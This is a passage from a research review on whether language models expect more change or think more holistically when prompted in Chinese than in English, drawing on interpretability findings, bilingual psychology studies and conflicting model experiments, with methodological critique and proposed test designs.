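For the overall mix to matter, something a model learns from English must carry over into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues looked for this inside Llama 2. A model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, and normally only the final list is converted into probabilities for the next token. The researchers also converted the lists from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. When they asked Llama 2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last layers.

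Wendler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this happens because the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no single language but are closer to English than to other languages, not because the model translates everything into English first. They suggested that this closeness to English could bias a model's answers in every language, though the models they studied had seen very little Chinese.

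Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes similar evidence from a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language, and the model then expressed the resulting concept of largeness in the language of the question. It also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. But Jermyn and Gurnee later found, in *Features & In-context learning*, that the measured overlap between translations rises with the length of the text, so the measure may include activity unrelated to meaning. This makes the amount of sharing uncertain, but it matters less for the experiment with "small", which traced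 particular concepts.

Finding the same activity in two languages doesn't prove that the model uses it in both. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Meanings Meet* by changing the activity. They averaged the internal activity of EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages, as it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages. Then, as the model translated "skirt" from Estonian into another language, they replaced its activity with that average. If the concept is shared, the model should now write "mill" in that other language.

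For most language pairs, the replacement produced the intended word at least as often as an ordinary translation request did. Körner and colleagues repeated the test on 26 versions of the model saved during training and found that shared concepts appear early. How well a language connected to them depended on its share of the training text, which was 3 to 4% for Chinese. They tested only nouns, but *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports shared mechanisms for three kinds of grammatical relationship, in four models and fifteen languages.

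The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the internal paths of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it completed statements about seven countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths for statements about China had an overlap of only 0.02 between American English and Chinese, but 0.89 between American and British English. When the language stayed American English and the country changed from the United States to China, the overlap was 0.19. So the language of the statement affected the path more than the country it was about.

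This challenges the idea that everything important happens in a shared space, at least for cultural knowledge in a small model. But the paths may include the steps that recognize and produce particular words, which have to differ between English and Chinese, so the overall score could be low even if the concepts in the middle are shared. Cho and colleagues didn't alter the paths to see which parts affected the answers, and they acknowledge that doing so would clarify what drives the difference.

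Hu and colleagues argue that concepts shared across languages contradict the assumption that each language calls up a distinct "cultural mind". On balance the evidence supports them, if a distinct mind means a self-contained set of concepts and expectations for each language. A model that uses the same features for "small" in Chinese and English doesn't seem to keep a separate set of concepts for each.

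But a model can share concepts across languages and still favor different ones depending on the language of the prompt. Suppose its shared concepts make "improve" and "worsen" equally likely as the next word. The software turns each word's score into a probability by raising *e* (about 2.718) to that score and dividing by the sum of the results for all words. If a Chinese prompt adds just 0.4 to the score for "improve", that word's share of the two words' combined probability rises from 50% to about 60%. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes earlier work as showing that models only partly separate what a text says from the language it is in, so such effects are possible.

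The language of a question can also indicate its setting. A question in Chinese about a poor student's prospects is more likely to concern someone in China, so a higher estimate could reflect knowledge of the country's growth, as it might have for the Beijing students. A tester can rule this out by stating where the events take place or by using invented places and products. None of the experiments on model internals tested predictions about how situations develop, so they don't show how large a language effect to expect. Researchers disagree about whether prompt language affects models' expectations of change.

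### What bilingual people add to the comparison

Researchers can change the language of a test without changing the person by testing bilingual people. Ji and colleagues (2004) gave students sets of three words and asked which two were most closely related. Given a monkey, a panda and bananas, a student could pair the monkey with the panda by category or with the bananas by relationship. Each student's score was the number of relational pairs minus the number of categorical pairs, over ten sets.

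The European Americans preferred categories. Chinese students at the same American university grouped more by relationship than the European Americans did, even when tested in English, so the difference between the groups didn't depend on language. Language also mattered for some of the Chinese students. Students at Beijing University averaged 3.24 in Chinese and 1.63 in English. Mainland students in the United States averaged 4.64 in Chinese and slightly below zero in English, although this was a small group. Students from Hong Kong and Singapore showed no significant language effect. In a second experiment, students in Beijing and Hong Kong took the test in both languages about two weeks apart, and again only the Beijing group shifted.

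If Chinese grammar or vocabulary made people think in terms of relationships, the Hong Kong students should have shifted too. Ji and colleagues suggest that when and where people learn English matters more. Children in Hong Kong and Singapore usually learn it early, in places where the two cultures mix, and may develop one set of concepts for both languages. Mainland students learn it later, mostly in class, so each language may bring different associations to mind.

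A model that learns many languages at once and develops shared concepts early in training seems closer to the Hong Kong students, which would suggest that prompt language has a small effect. The analogy is loose, though, because the students' families and schools could also shape their thinking, whatever language a test used, while a model has only its training. The human study also lacked one of the four combinations, because Ji and colleagues found it almost impossible to recruit Americans who could read and write Chinese. Experiments with models can easily fill that gap.

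Cultural cues other than language have produced less reliable results. In a 1997 experiment by Ying-yi Hong and colleagues, Hong Kong students looked at pictures of either American icons, such as Mickey Mouse, or Chinese ones, such as the Great Wall, and then explained why one fish was swimming ahead of a group. Those who had seen American icons were more confident that the fish was leading the others, an internal explanation, than that the others were chasing it. Psychologists took this as evidence that one person can have two cultural outlooks and switch between them on cue. Some researchers expect prompt language to work the same way in models.

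Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, tried to reproduce the effect in six preregistered experiments with 2,671 participants in total, and failed each time. The original experiment found a difference in confidence of 0.38 standard deviations, while the pooled difference in the new experiments was about 0.04 in the opposite direction. They ran one experiment entirely in English and another entirely in Chinese, in case the test language was cancelling the effect of the pictures, but that made no difference.

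Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the most likely explanation is that Hong Kong has changed since 1997, partly because other studies had found the effect. But they also found no effect among people aged 30 and over, many of whom grew up when the city's two cultures were supposedly more balanced. It seems at least as plausible that the much smaller original experiment overestimated the effect or found one by chance.

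Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*. Among 107 students in Hong Kong and 272 in mainland China, American pictures led to more internal explanations than Chinese pictures did. The differences were about 1.5 and 1.1 standard deviations, several times larger than in 1997. These studies had no registered plan, and they asked participants which country each picture symbolized, which may have revealed the studies' purpose.

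Wang and colleagues also measured whether students saw themselves as changeable and contradictory, which is closer to a folk theory of change than explanations about fish are. The mainland students scored higher on this measure after seeing American pictures than after seeing Chinese ones. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse. The researchers suggest that American pictures reminded the students of their conflicting identities. If so, a cue from one culture doesn't simply bring out that culture's typical way of thinking.

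Whether a model's outlook changes with the language is therefore a poor test of whether it resembles people. Some bilinguals in the 2004 study shifted and others didn't, but the bilinguals differed from Americans in both languages. The closest equivalent would be two models that differ from each other in both English and Chinese. A tester would still have to find out whether the training text or post-training caused the difference.

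## Direct tests of whether models expect change

Two studies have given language models an expectation-of-change task in English and Chinese, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that two models gave higher probabilities of change in Chinese than in English. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested eight newer models and found almost no difference between the languages.

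### Higher estimates of change in Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 the same seven psychological measures in each language. Four concerned social orientation, which is whether someone puts individual or group goals first. In some of these, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" or chose pairs of overlapping circles to show how close a person is to family, friends or colleagues. For the other three, which concerned thinking style, the models explained people's behavior, judged arguments that were logically valid but had implausible conclusions, and estimated how likely situations were to change.

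The change task had only four questions, according to Sun and Wang. One, taken from Ji and colleagues' 2001 paper, was whether two children who fight at kindergarten will become lovers. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the researchers ran each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, resetting the system each time to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. The models consistently gave higher probabilities of change in Chinese. On the social measures, both models also chose circles that overlapped more in Chinese. Because one model came from an American company and the other from a Chinese company, and both shifted in the same direction, prompt language explains the pattern better than model origin does.

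Zhang and Lu told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioral science, where researchers often call a difference of 0.5 standard deviations medium and 0.8 large. These effects can't be compared with the gap of 1.6 standard deviations between the Beijing and Michigan students. The students' standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, while a model's measures how much its answers vary from run to run, which may be very little.

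A small gap between a model's answers can look large when measured in standard deviations. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, an experiment on another topic, ChatGPT-4o gave the same description an average depression rating of 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese. The ratings varied so little that this 1.5-point gap amounts to about 0.4 standard deviations. A comparison between models and people in percentage points would be fairer. The Beijing students' average estimate of change was 20 points higher than the Michigan students', so a model that reproduced the human difference should give estimates about 20 points higher in Chinese than in English.

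Lu, Song and Zhang also tried cultural prompting, telling the models in English, "You are an average person born and living in China." The English answers became more group-oriented and holistic, and closely resembled the usual answers in Chinese. So the models can produce the pattern without a prompt in Chinese, though they may be repeating stereotypes rather than showing a default tendency. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that an overly specific prompt may measure how a model follows instructions rather than any disposition of its own.

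Prompting in Chinese can also have the opposite effect from saying that the person described lives in China. In the depression experiment, ChatGPT-4o gave lower ratings when prompted in Chinese than in English, but higher ratings when the people described lived in China than when they lived in the United States.

### Why 100 runs are not 100 participants

When a model answers the same four questions 100 times, every answer comes from the same parameters, unlike answers from 100 students with different life experiences. More runs give a better estimate of how this model answers these four questions, but almost no evidence of how it would answer a fifth.

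Suppose the gap between a model's Chinese and English answers varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its answers to any one question also vary by 10 points from run to run. If a tester asks *k* questions *n* times in each language, the standard error of the average gap is

√(10²/*k* + 2 × 10²/(*kn*)).

With four questions and 100 runs, this is about 5 points. Increasing the runs to 10,000 would still leave it at about 5, because the first term depends only on the number of questions. Asking 30 questions once in each language would reduce it to 3.2, with 60 answers instead of 800.

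A test that treats runs as participants leaves out the first term and gives a standard error of 0.7. A gap of 6 points would then be more than eight standard errors from zero and look like overwhelming evidence. The correct figure is 1.2 standard errors, which the choice of questions could easily produce. Lin similarly warns against analyzing 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people.

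*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces the general mistake to a 1973 paper by Clark on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", drawing conclusions about language in general from the particular words in an experiment. The 2024 paper adds that changes in wording that make no difference to people may still affect a model, so the choice of questions could matter even more when testing models.

The figure of 100 runs comes from a standard sample-size calculation. Hu and colleagues, who followed Lu, Song and Zhang's procedure, explain that 100 runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. But the calculation assumes that the observations are independent.

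Ji and colleagues' first study also used only four questions, so it is similarly unclear how far its results generalize. They addressed this by using other materials, such as graphs and drawings. Lu, Song and Zhang's other six measures partly address the same doubt. The arguments with implausible conclusions are particularly useful because the models were more likely to reject them in Chinese, which a habit of agreeing or giving higher numbers in Chinese would not explain. Still, the other measures are about groups, explanations and logic, so they are better evidence for a broad effect of language than for a specific expectation of change.

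Another of their findings suggests a different explanation for the change task. In Chinese, the models gave more context-dependent answers and more often gave a range instead of a single number, which Lu, Song and Zhang take as a sign of holistic thinking. Giving ranges could also make the models appear to expect more change. Suppose a model says in English that the fighting children have a 5% chance of becoming lovers, and in Chinese that the chance is between 5% and 50%. The midpoint of the Chinese answer is 27.5%, over five times as high, although the answer has mainly become less definite. Whether this affected the results depends on how the researchers scored ranges.

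### Eight models and thirty relationships

Sun and Wang wrote 30 short scenarios about two people, each followed by a prediction about their relationship. Models from four American and four Chinese companies rated how likely each prediction was, from 1 to 7, and gave a reason. Lu, Song and Zhang hadn't released their questions or prompts, so Sun and Wang tested the same idea with their own materials.

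| Model | Average in English | Average in Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.50 | 3.73 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.07 | 3.30 | +0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.90 | 3.80 | −0.10 |
| Grok 4 | 3.87 | 3.73 | −0.13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 3.30 | 3.40 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.80 | 3.83 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.70 | 3.60 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93 | 3.63 | −0.30 |

On average, the Chinese ratings were 0.004 points lower. Each language had 240 ratings, so this amounts to one point in total. The differences for GPT (p = .017) and Kimi (p = .005) were statistically significant, but in opposite directions. Testing eight models raises the chance of a false positive, and with the usual correction (0.05 divided by eight) only Kimi's difference would remain significant.

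These results are strong evidence against a human-sized language gap in these models, at least with these prompts. Twenty points on a 0–100% scale correspond to roughly 1.2 points on a 1–7 scale. If we treat the eight models as independent units, the margin of error around the average difference is about 0.16 points. Even GPT's rise is only about a fifth of the human gap.

Model origin made little difference either. Sun and Wang mislabel DeepSeek as an English-origin model in these results, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion. The American companies' models averaged 3.58 in English and 3.64 in Chinese, and the Chinese companies' models averaged 3.68 and 3.62. The similarity could reflect either similar mixes of training text or post-training that makes answers uniform.

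GPT and ERNIE, the two model families that Lu, Song and Zhang tested, both gave higher ratings in Chinese, which weakly supports the earlier result. But ERNIE's increase could easily be chance, and Gemini's was as large as GPT's.

### One sentence about people changing

In another experiment, Sun and Wang compared the effect of language with that of context. They asked the same models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely various situations were to improve. In one scenario, two people were in conflict, and the question was whether their relationship would get better. The researchers added a sentence such as "People often grow, adapt, and change as time passes" to half of the prompts.

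The added sentence raised the average rating by 16.5 percentage points, while the average difference between Chinese and English was about half a point. Sun and Wang report an effect of about 2.1 standard deviations for the sentence and 0.045 for language. DeepSeek and Qwen gave significantly higher ratings in Chinese, but only by 2.5 and 1.5 points.

This result shows that the lack of a language effect isn't simply due to the models giving every scenario the same rating. The questions about conflict also resemble Ji and colleagues' original task, because they involve a possible change for the better.

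The size of the effect is less informative, though. The sentence states that people change, and the question is whether two people will change, so a model should take the sentence into account. The published prompt also includes a worked example that contains the sentence, gives a score of 0.7, and explains that the mention of growth and change makes improvement likely. The models had therefore just been shown how the sentence should affect their answer. With a different example, the effect might have been much smaller.

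### Could the instructions have hidden a difference?

The instructions are the most serious problem with the null result. The published prompt includes the instruction "Base your ratings solely on the information in the scenario". It also forbids assumptions about unstated details, such as cultural background, and requires a neutral 4 if the scenario lacks enough information. This prompt is a general example, and the relationship task may not have included the rule about neutral ratings. But Sun and Wang say explanations in that task also had to be based solely on scenario details.

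People use a folk theory of change when they lack the details to predict what will happen. The story of a couple who have dated for two years gives no indication of whether they will break up after graduation, so a student has to rely on a general sense of how relationships change. A model that follows the instructions has to ignore that sense, and might answer 4 in either language. The averages in the table, between 3.07 and 3.93, are consistent with this. But a mixture of high and low ratings could produce the same averages, so the share of 4s would be more informative.

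One reason for such an instruction is that models fill in background that a prompt doesn't mention, as Lin (2025) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. A model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may assume that competitors' prices have changed too. Lin recommends constraining irrelevant context, which here could include the country where a story takes place. But a tester can do that by stating the country, whereas banning every assumption removes the belief that the task is meant to measure.

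A high rating shows an expectation of change only if the statement predicts change. Suppose half of the 30 statements say that two people will drift apart and half say that they will stay friends. A model that expected more change in Chinese would raise its ratings of the first half and lower its ratings of the second, and the average difference could be zero. Sun and Wang's overall averages can't rule this out. Anyone could check by sorting the released items into predictions of change and predictions of continuity, then comparing the languages within each group.

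How they describe the results also adds to this doubt. They write that GPT did "better" with Chinese prompts because its ratings were higher, but a forecast about two imaginary friends has no correct answer. If they meant the scale to measure expectations of change, a higher rating would mean a different expectation rather than better performance.

This problem affects the improvement experiment less, because all of its questions asked about movement in one direction. However, its prompt included the ban on assumptions. The experiment also can't separate an expectation of change from optimism unless it includes an equal number of good situations that might get worse.

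### Why the two studies might disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, so no single difference can explain the disagreement with certainty.

| | GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 study | Eight-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | gpt-4-1106-preview and ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205 | the 2025 models in the table above |
| Questions about change | 4 | 30, all about relationships |
| Answer format | a probability | a rating from 1 to 7 |
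| Repetition | 100 runs in each language | one rating per item in each language |
| Instructions | general | detailed rules and worked examples |
| Required reasons | none | 20 to 50 words |
| Temperature | 0, according to the later study | 0 |

If the last row is right, temperature doesn't explain why the results differ, but it affects how to interpret both. A temperature of zero makes the 100 runs even less informative, and it can also hide a difference between languages. Suppose a model gives a rating of 4 a probability of 60% in English and 50% in Chinese, and a rating of 5 a probability of 20% in English and 40% in Chinese. The model leans more towards change in Chinese, but at temperature zero it answers 4 in both languages. Such differences could have been common in the eight-model study without appearing in its averages. Lin also warns that the setting with the most repeatable answers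 may be the least representative of ordinary use.

Asking models to justify their scores seems less likely to affect those scores than Sun and Wang suggest. They asked for justifications to encourage more deliberate answers, but the published output format puts the score before the reasoning. A language model writes in order, so an explanation that follows the score can't affect it. The instruction to give a reason could still make a model more cautious, and some models produce hidden reasoning before their visible answer.

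The newer models might also differ less between languages. A company that trains its models to give consistent answers in many languages could remove a gap that existed in 2023. But the model versions and the instructions changed together, so either could explain the result. The instructions seem at least as plausible an explanation, because they explicitly barred the models from using background beliefs.

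Sun and Wang's other experiments are weaker evidence against Lu, Song and Zhang than the relationship task. In their experiment on explanations of behavior, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both English and Chinese. Lu, Song and Zhang had already found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so their account predicts little difference between the languages. Sun and Wang write that the models in their logic experiment judged whether arguments were intuitively acceptable, but the detailed results compare the models' accuracy on factual and reasoning questions.

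Some of their criticisms are stronger. A result is hard to check without the questions and prompts, and testing two models reveals little about Chinese and American models in general. They also note that only one of the seven tasks used unpublished material, so the models may have been repeating published answers.

Sun and Wang object that Lu, Song and Zhang attribute human-like culture to models, but this is partly a dispute about words. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they don't think generative AI has culture in the way people do, and that its tendencies probably reflect patterns in the training text. Sun and Wang likewise say that models encode statistical traces of culture. They suggest that an excess of collectivist text in Chinese might explain the original results "rather than cultural cognition". But a tendency learned from such text would still be evidence for inheritance.

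Sun and Wang say they sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original paper, and that the journal declined them because it didn't think they seriously challenged the conclusions. Lu, Song and Zhang do not appear to have published a reply. The journal's decision is weak evidence of whether the effect is real, because the relationship task is a reasonable challenge even if other parts of the critique are not.

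### Later tests, and what would settle the question

The closest later study, by Hu and colleagues, cites both papers but has no expectation-of-change task. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) includes a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, but measures individualism rather than expectations of change. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published expectation-of-change test of any model released that year.

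Prompt language can affect models on some subjects. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based. It also tested Portuguese, to check whether any language other than English would have the same effect, and found an average shift only about one-seventh as large. These results may not carry over to predictions about friendships, which may differ less between Chinese and English text than political positions do.

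A better test of whether models expect change would start by running the same models with both sets of instructions. If removing the ban on background assumptions produces a gap between Chinese and English, the ban was hiding it. If GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 still show a gap under the strict instructions while newer models show none under the loose ones, the models must have changed. The original versions of GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 may no longer be available, but several of the Chinese models in the later study have downloadable weights, so a tester could at least run those with both sets of instructions.

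Every scenario should come with two questions, one about change and one about continuity. If *C* is the percentage chance a model gives that a couple will break up and *S* is the chance it gives that they will stay together, the score is (*C* + 100 − *S*)/2. A model that answers 60% and 40% scores 60, while one that answers 60% to both, or 50% to both, scores 50. Comparing this score between languages removes the simplest effects of favoring high numbers or the middle of the scale. The tester should also keep the two original answers, because a model that hedges more in Chinese will still score closer to 50 in that language.

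The scenarios should include the four original questions and many new ones, to check whether the model is repeating published answers. The new ones should begin with good, bad and neutral situations in equal numbers, so that optimism isn't mistaken for an expectation of change. About 40 new scenarios, with ten runs of each at a temperature of 1, would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, assuming the same variation as in the earlier example. The analysis should treat the runs for each scenario as a single unit.

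Naming the country in the story would separate the effect of the language from the effect of the setting. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* uses a related method. It adds a sentence such as "I am from India" and compares languages while keeping that sentence the same. Testing a third language, such as Portuguese, would show whether a gap is specific to Chinese.

Newer models complicate these tests because they often write out their reasoning before they answer, and can do so in a different language from the question. In an experiment on moral judgements, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested all four combinations of English and Chinese for the question and the reasoning. Across eight models, the Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English. This is partly because written Chinese is more compact, but the models may also have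 skipped steps. A difference between a model's English and Chinese forecasts could therefore come from how much it reasons in each language, even if English and Chinese text contained the same beliefs about change.

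## What wider measures of cultural thinking style show

Most research on culture in language models uses broader measures than the expectation-of-change task. Some studies give models questionnaires on holistic and analytic thinking, which cover belief in change as only one part. Others measure attention, emotions or values, but not belief in change. These results are evidence about folk theories of change only if models that score as more holistic overall also expect more change.

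### Questionnaires that include belief in change

The most widely used questionnaire, the Analysis-Holism Scale, has 24 statements, six on each of four topics: attention to the whole or to its parts, how interconnected causes are, tolerance of contradiction, and change. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The total score is the average of all 24 ratings, and a higher score means more holistic thinking.

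Aytürk, Göktaş and colleagues (2026), in *The AHS-R*, quote one of the change statements, that an event moving in a certain direction "will continue to move toward that direction". Agreement is the linear answer, so researchers reverse the rating by subtracting it from 8, which turns a 6 into a 2. Five of the six change statements need this reversal. Someone who strongly agreed with all six, rating each a 7, would score (5 × 1 + 7)/6 = 2 on change and look very linear. A habit of giving high numbers would therefore look like an expectation that trends will continue, whereas in Ji and colleagues' four scenarios it would have looked like an expectation of change.

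Aytürk and colleagues gave a longer version of the scale to 631 adults in Turkey and tested whether its parts reflect one general tendency to think holistically. The change part had a loading of −0.49 on that tendency, so people who were more holistic in other respects tended to score lower on belief in change. The researchers dropped change from their revised scale and advised others not to interpret change scores as part of holistic thinking. They couldn't tell whether belief in change is separate from holistic thinking or whether the reversed statements confused people.

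The link is positive in some samples. Among 346 students in the same project, belief in change rose slightly with tolerance of contradiction (r = 0.26). Lux, Grover and Teo (2021), in *Development and Validation of the Holistic Cognition Scale*, found that change fitted well with the other parts of their questionnaire among employed adults in Australia. However, all four of its change statements, such as "An honest person can be expected to stay honest in the future," also had to be reverse-scored. Because these results are mixed, a person's total score for holistic thinking is a poor guide to whether they expect change.

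The Dialectical Self Scale measures naive dialecticism in how people see themselves. People rate 32 statements, again from 1 to 7, and their score is the average rating after reverse-scoring where necessary. According to *Of Mice and Culture*, the scale's three parts cover tolerance of contradictory views about oneself, change in one's beliefs, and change in one's behavior from one situation to another. *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs* gives the sample statement "When I hear two sides of an argument, I often agree with both", and *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* gives "I often change the way I am, depending on who I am with".

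A person can agree with both statements and still expect rents to keep rising, because neither is about how situations develop. A model's ratings are even harder to interpret, because a model has no friends or colleagues to act differently around. They might describe a typical person or the assistant character that post-training gave the model.

### How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, gave both questionnaires to two OpenAI models, now several generations old. They added a scale of independent and interdependent self-image, which measures whether people see themselves as separate individuals or as members of groups. The models also did a version of the grouping task, choosing whether a train goes with a bus (both are vehicles) or with tracks (which it runs on). Each model completed each measure ten times.

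| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Published human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis-Holism Scale | 5.35 | 5.01 | 4.87 |
| Dialectical Self Scale | 4.59 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Independent self-image | 6.98 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Interdependent self-image | 5.85 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Share of relational pairs | 0.87 | 0.85 | none given |

Jin and colleagues conclude that both models lean towards holistic thinking in how they process information, but towards neither East nor West in their values. GPT-4's holistic lean on the questionnaire is slight, at 0.14 points above the human average. That is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would put it above roughly 61% of people. The published analysis finds the difference highly significant only because the model's ten runs hardly varied. Jin and colleagues also compared the models with a single average for each questionnaire, not with separate Chinese and American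 averages, so an above-average score isn't necessarily closer to a Chinese average.

They did not report the change part separately, and an overall average can hide it. A model that averaged 5.5 on attention, causes and contradiction but only 3.5 on change would have an overall average of 5.0, almost the same as GPT-4's, even though it leaned towards linear expectations.

GPT-3.5's scores also seem to reflect a tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given. It almost always strongly agreed with the statements about independence, yet it also scored well above the human average on interdependence. This tendency would raise scores on statements where agreement is the holistic answer and lower the change score, so the total could rise while the change score fell.

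The grouping task avoids this problem because the models had to choose between pairs. Both chose relational pairs more often than the average for most Chinese provinces in Jin and colleagues' comparison data. But this could be a side effect of learning to predict text. "Train" and "tracks" often occur in the same sentence, so a model is likely to associate them whatever the writer's culture. The result gives no reason to expect the same model to predict reversals.

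### Eight tasks in two languages

Hu and colleagues used tasks instead of questionnaires for much of their 2026 study, partly to see whether a pattern in text would also appear in pictures. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, with Baidu's iRAG-1.0. They set the temperature to 1 so that answers could vary between the 100 runs.

Four of the eight tasks concerned thinking style. The image generators drew a landscape with a house, a tree, a river, a person and a horizon, and could add other things. The language models described a scene, rated ten possible reasons why a colleague kept arriving late, and grouped words by category or relationship. In human studies, East Asian participants have tended to draw more objects and higher horizons, and to mention more of the background. They have also tended to blame individuals less and groups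 or situations more, and to prefer pairing words by relationship.

| Measure | East Asian participants tend to score | Baidu | OpenAI | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects in the landscape | higher | 8.1 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Height of the horizon, in pixels | higher | 520 | 533 | 523 | 530 |
| Background objects in the description | higher | 12.3 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
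| Individual explanations (1–7) | lower | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Collective explanations (1–7) | higher | 3.17 | 2.81 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Relational minus categorical pairs | higher | 6.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

On four of these six measures, the difference between the companies was the opposite of the human pattern. Prompt language matched the pattern more often. Chinese prompts shifted three measures in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction, and the other two differences were not significant. But two of the three expected shifts were only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

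The other four tasks concerned emotion, where American participants have tended to value excitement and East Asian participants calm. The pictures of success fitted this pattern. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced 113 excited scenes and 2 calm ones, while Baidu's iRAG produced 79 and 41. In the text tasks, ERNIE rated both excitement and calm as more desirable than GPT-4o did, and English prompts produced higher ratings of both than Chinese prompts did. These text results seem to reflect how strongly the models express emotion rather than which emotions they favor.

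Across all the measures, Hu and colleagues list 18 comparisons with human results. Differences by model origin matched the human pattern in seven and contradicted it in nine. Differences by prompt language matched it in eight and contradicted it in seven. The rest showed no significant difference. The effects therefore matched the human direction about as often as chance would predict.

### Is there a "machine culture"?

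Hu and colleagues conclude that models neither reflect their developers' culture nor switch between cultures as some bilingual people do. They propose that models have a "machine culture" of their own, meaning regularities in output rather than beliefs or values. They attribute these regularities to blending text from many cultures and then training the model to be a helpful assistant, and they expect them to be unstable when the prompt changes.

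The best evidence for this is ERNIE's ratings of how often it would ideally feel calm emotions. When prompted in English, it gave the maximum of 5 in all 100 runs. People don't answer like that, and Hu and colleagues attribute it to post-training that rewards a positive tone, which could hide any cultural difference. GPT-4o was much less extreme, averaging 3.9 for excited emotions in Chinese and 4.1 in English, so the effect isn't equally strong in both models.

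If there were one machine culture, models from different companies should also share some trait that distinguishes them from people. But GPT-4o and ERNIE often differed sharply. Their object counts in the scene descriptions were 2.4 standard deviations apart, though the standard deviation here measures variation between runs. The study also tested only one language model from each country, too few to show what models in general have in common. "Machine culture" is a reasonable name for results that fit no human group, but so far it is of little help in predicting the result of a new test.

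In the grouping task, the two models' average scores in Chinese and English were almost identical because prompt language had clear but opposite effects on them. Hu and colleagues emphasize that ERNIE went against the human pattern, scoring 6.8 in English and 5.3 in Chinese. But GPT-4o rose from 7.3 in English to 8.9 in Chinese, the same direction in which Beijing students shifted in Ji and colleagues' 2004 study. Sun and Wang found a similar split in predictions about relationships, where GPT's ratings rose in Chinese and Kimi's fell.

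Some of the effects may not come from the language models. The image generators made the landscapes and success pictures. Other models scored the pictures and counted words in the descriptions, and the researchers did not check those scores against human ones. They also gave the picture-scoring models instructions in the same language as the original prompt. If a scoring model counts more objects when instructed in Chinese, pictures from Chinese prompts will seem to contain more objects even when they don't. Each task had only one standard prompt, although Hu and colleagues note that small changes in format can alter a model's answers considerably.

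None of the eight tasks measures expectation of change, so the study can't settle whether Lu and colleagues were right that models expect more change in Chinese. It does weaken one argument for that effect, that a Chinese prompt brings out a whole East Asian style of thought. If that were true, the prompt should have moved most of these measures together.

### Chinese and American models compared again

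In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice versions of established psychological scales to ChatGPT-3.5 and 4 and to Baidu's ErnieBot-3.5 and 4. They reached the more traditional conclusion that each company's models largely reflected the norms, values and thinking tendencies of the culture their training data came from.

Tan and colleagues may have found a different result from Hu and colleagues because they tested earlier versions of ERNIE. Companies may since have adopted more similar training text or post-training. The difference could equally come from the measures. A model can agree with a statement about the importance of context, as Chinese participants often do, without mentioning more of the background when it describes a picture. Neither study tested models from several companies in each country.

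Tan and colleagues also found in an experiment that people who worked with a model from their own cultural background produced more useful, but not more original, solutions to local problems. The match made no difference for global problems. A field study based on reports from employees and their supervisors gave the same results. So a model's cultural background may have practical effects, but these studies don't separate its expectations about change from its other cultural knowledge. Knowledge of local customs alone could explain the benefit for local problems.

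A 2026 conference paper, *Cultural Bias in Generative AI’s Academic Motivation and Mindset Responses*, tested GPT on beliefs about learning. The model scored higher in Chinese than in English on wanting to outperform others and on wanting to avoid doing worse than them, and lower on growth mindset.

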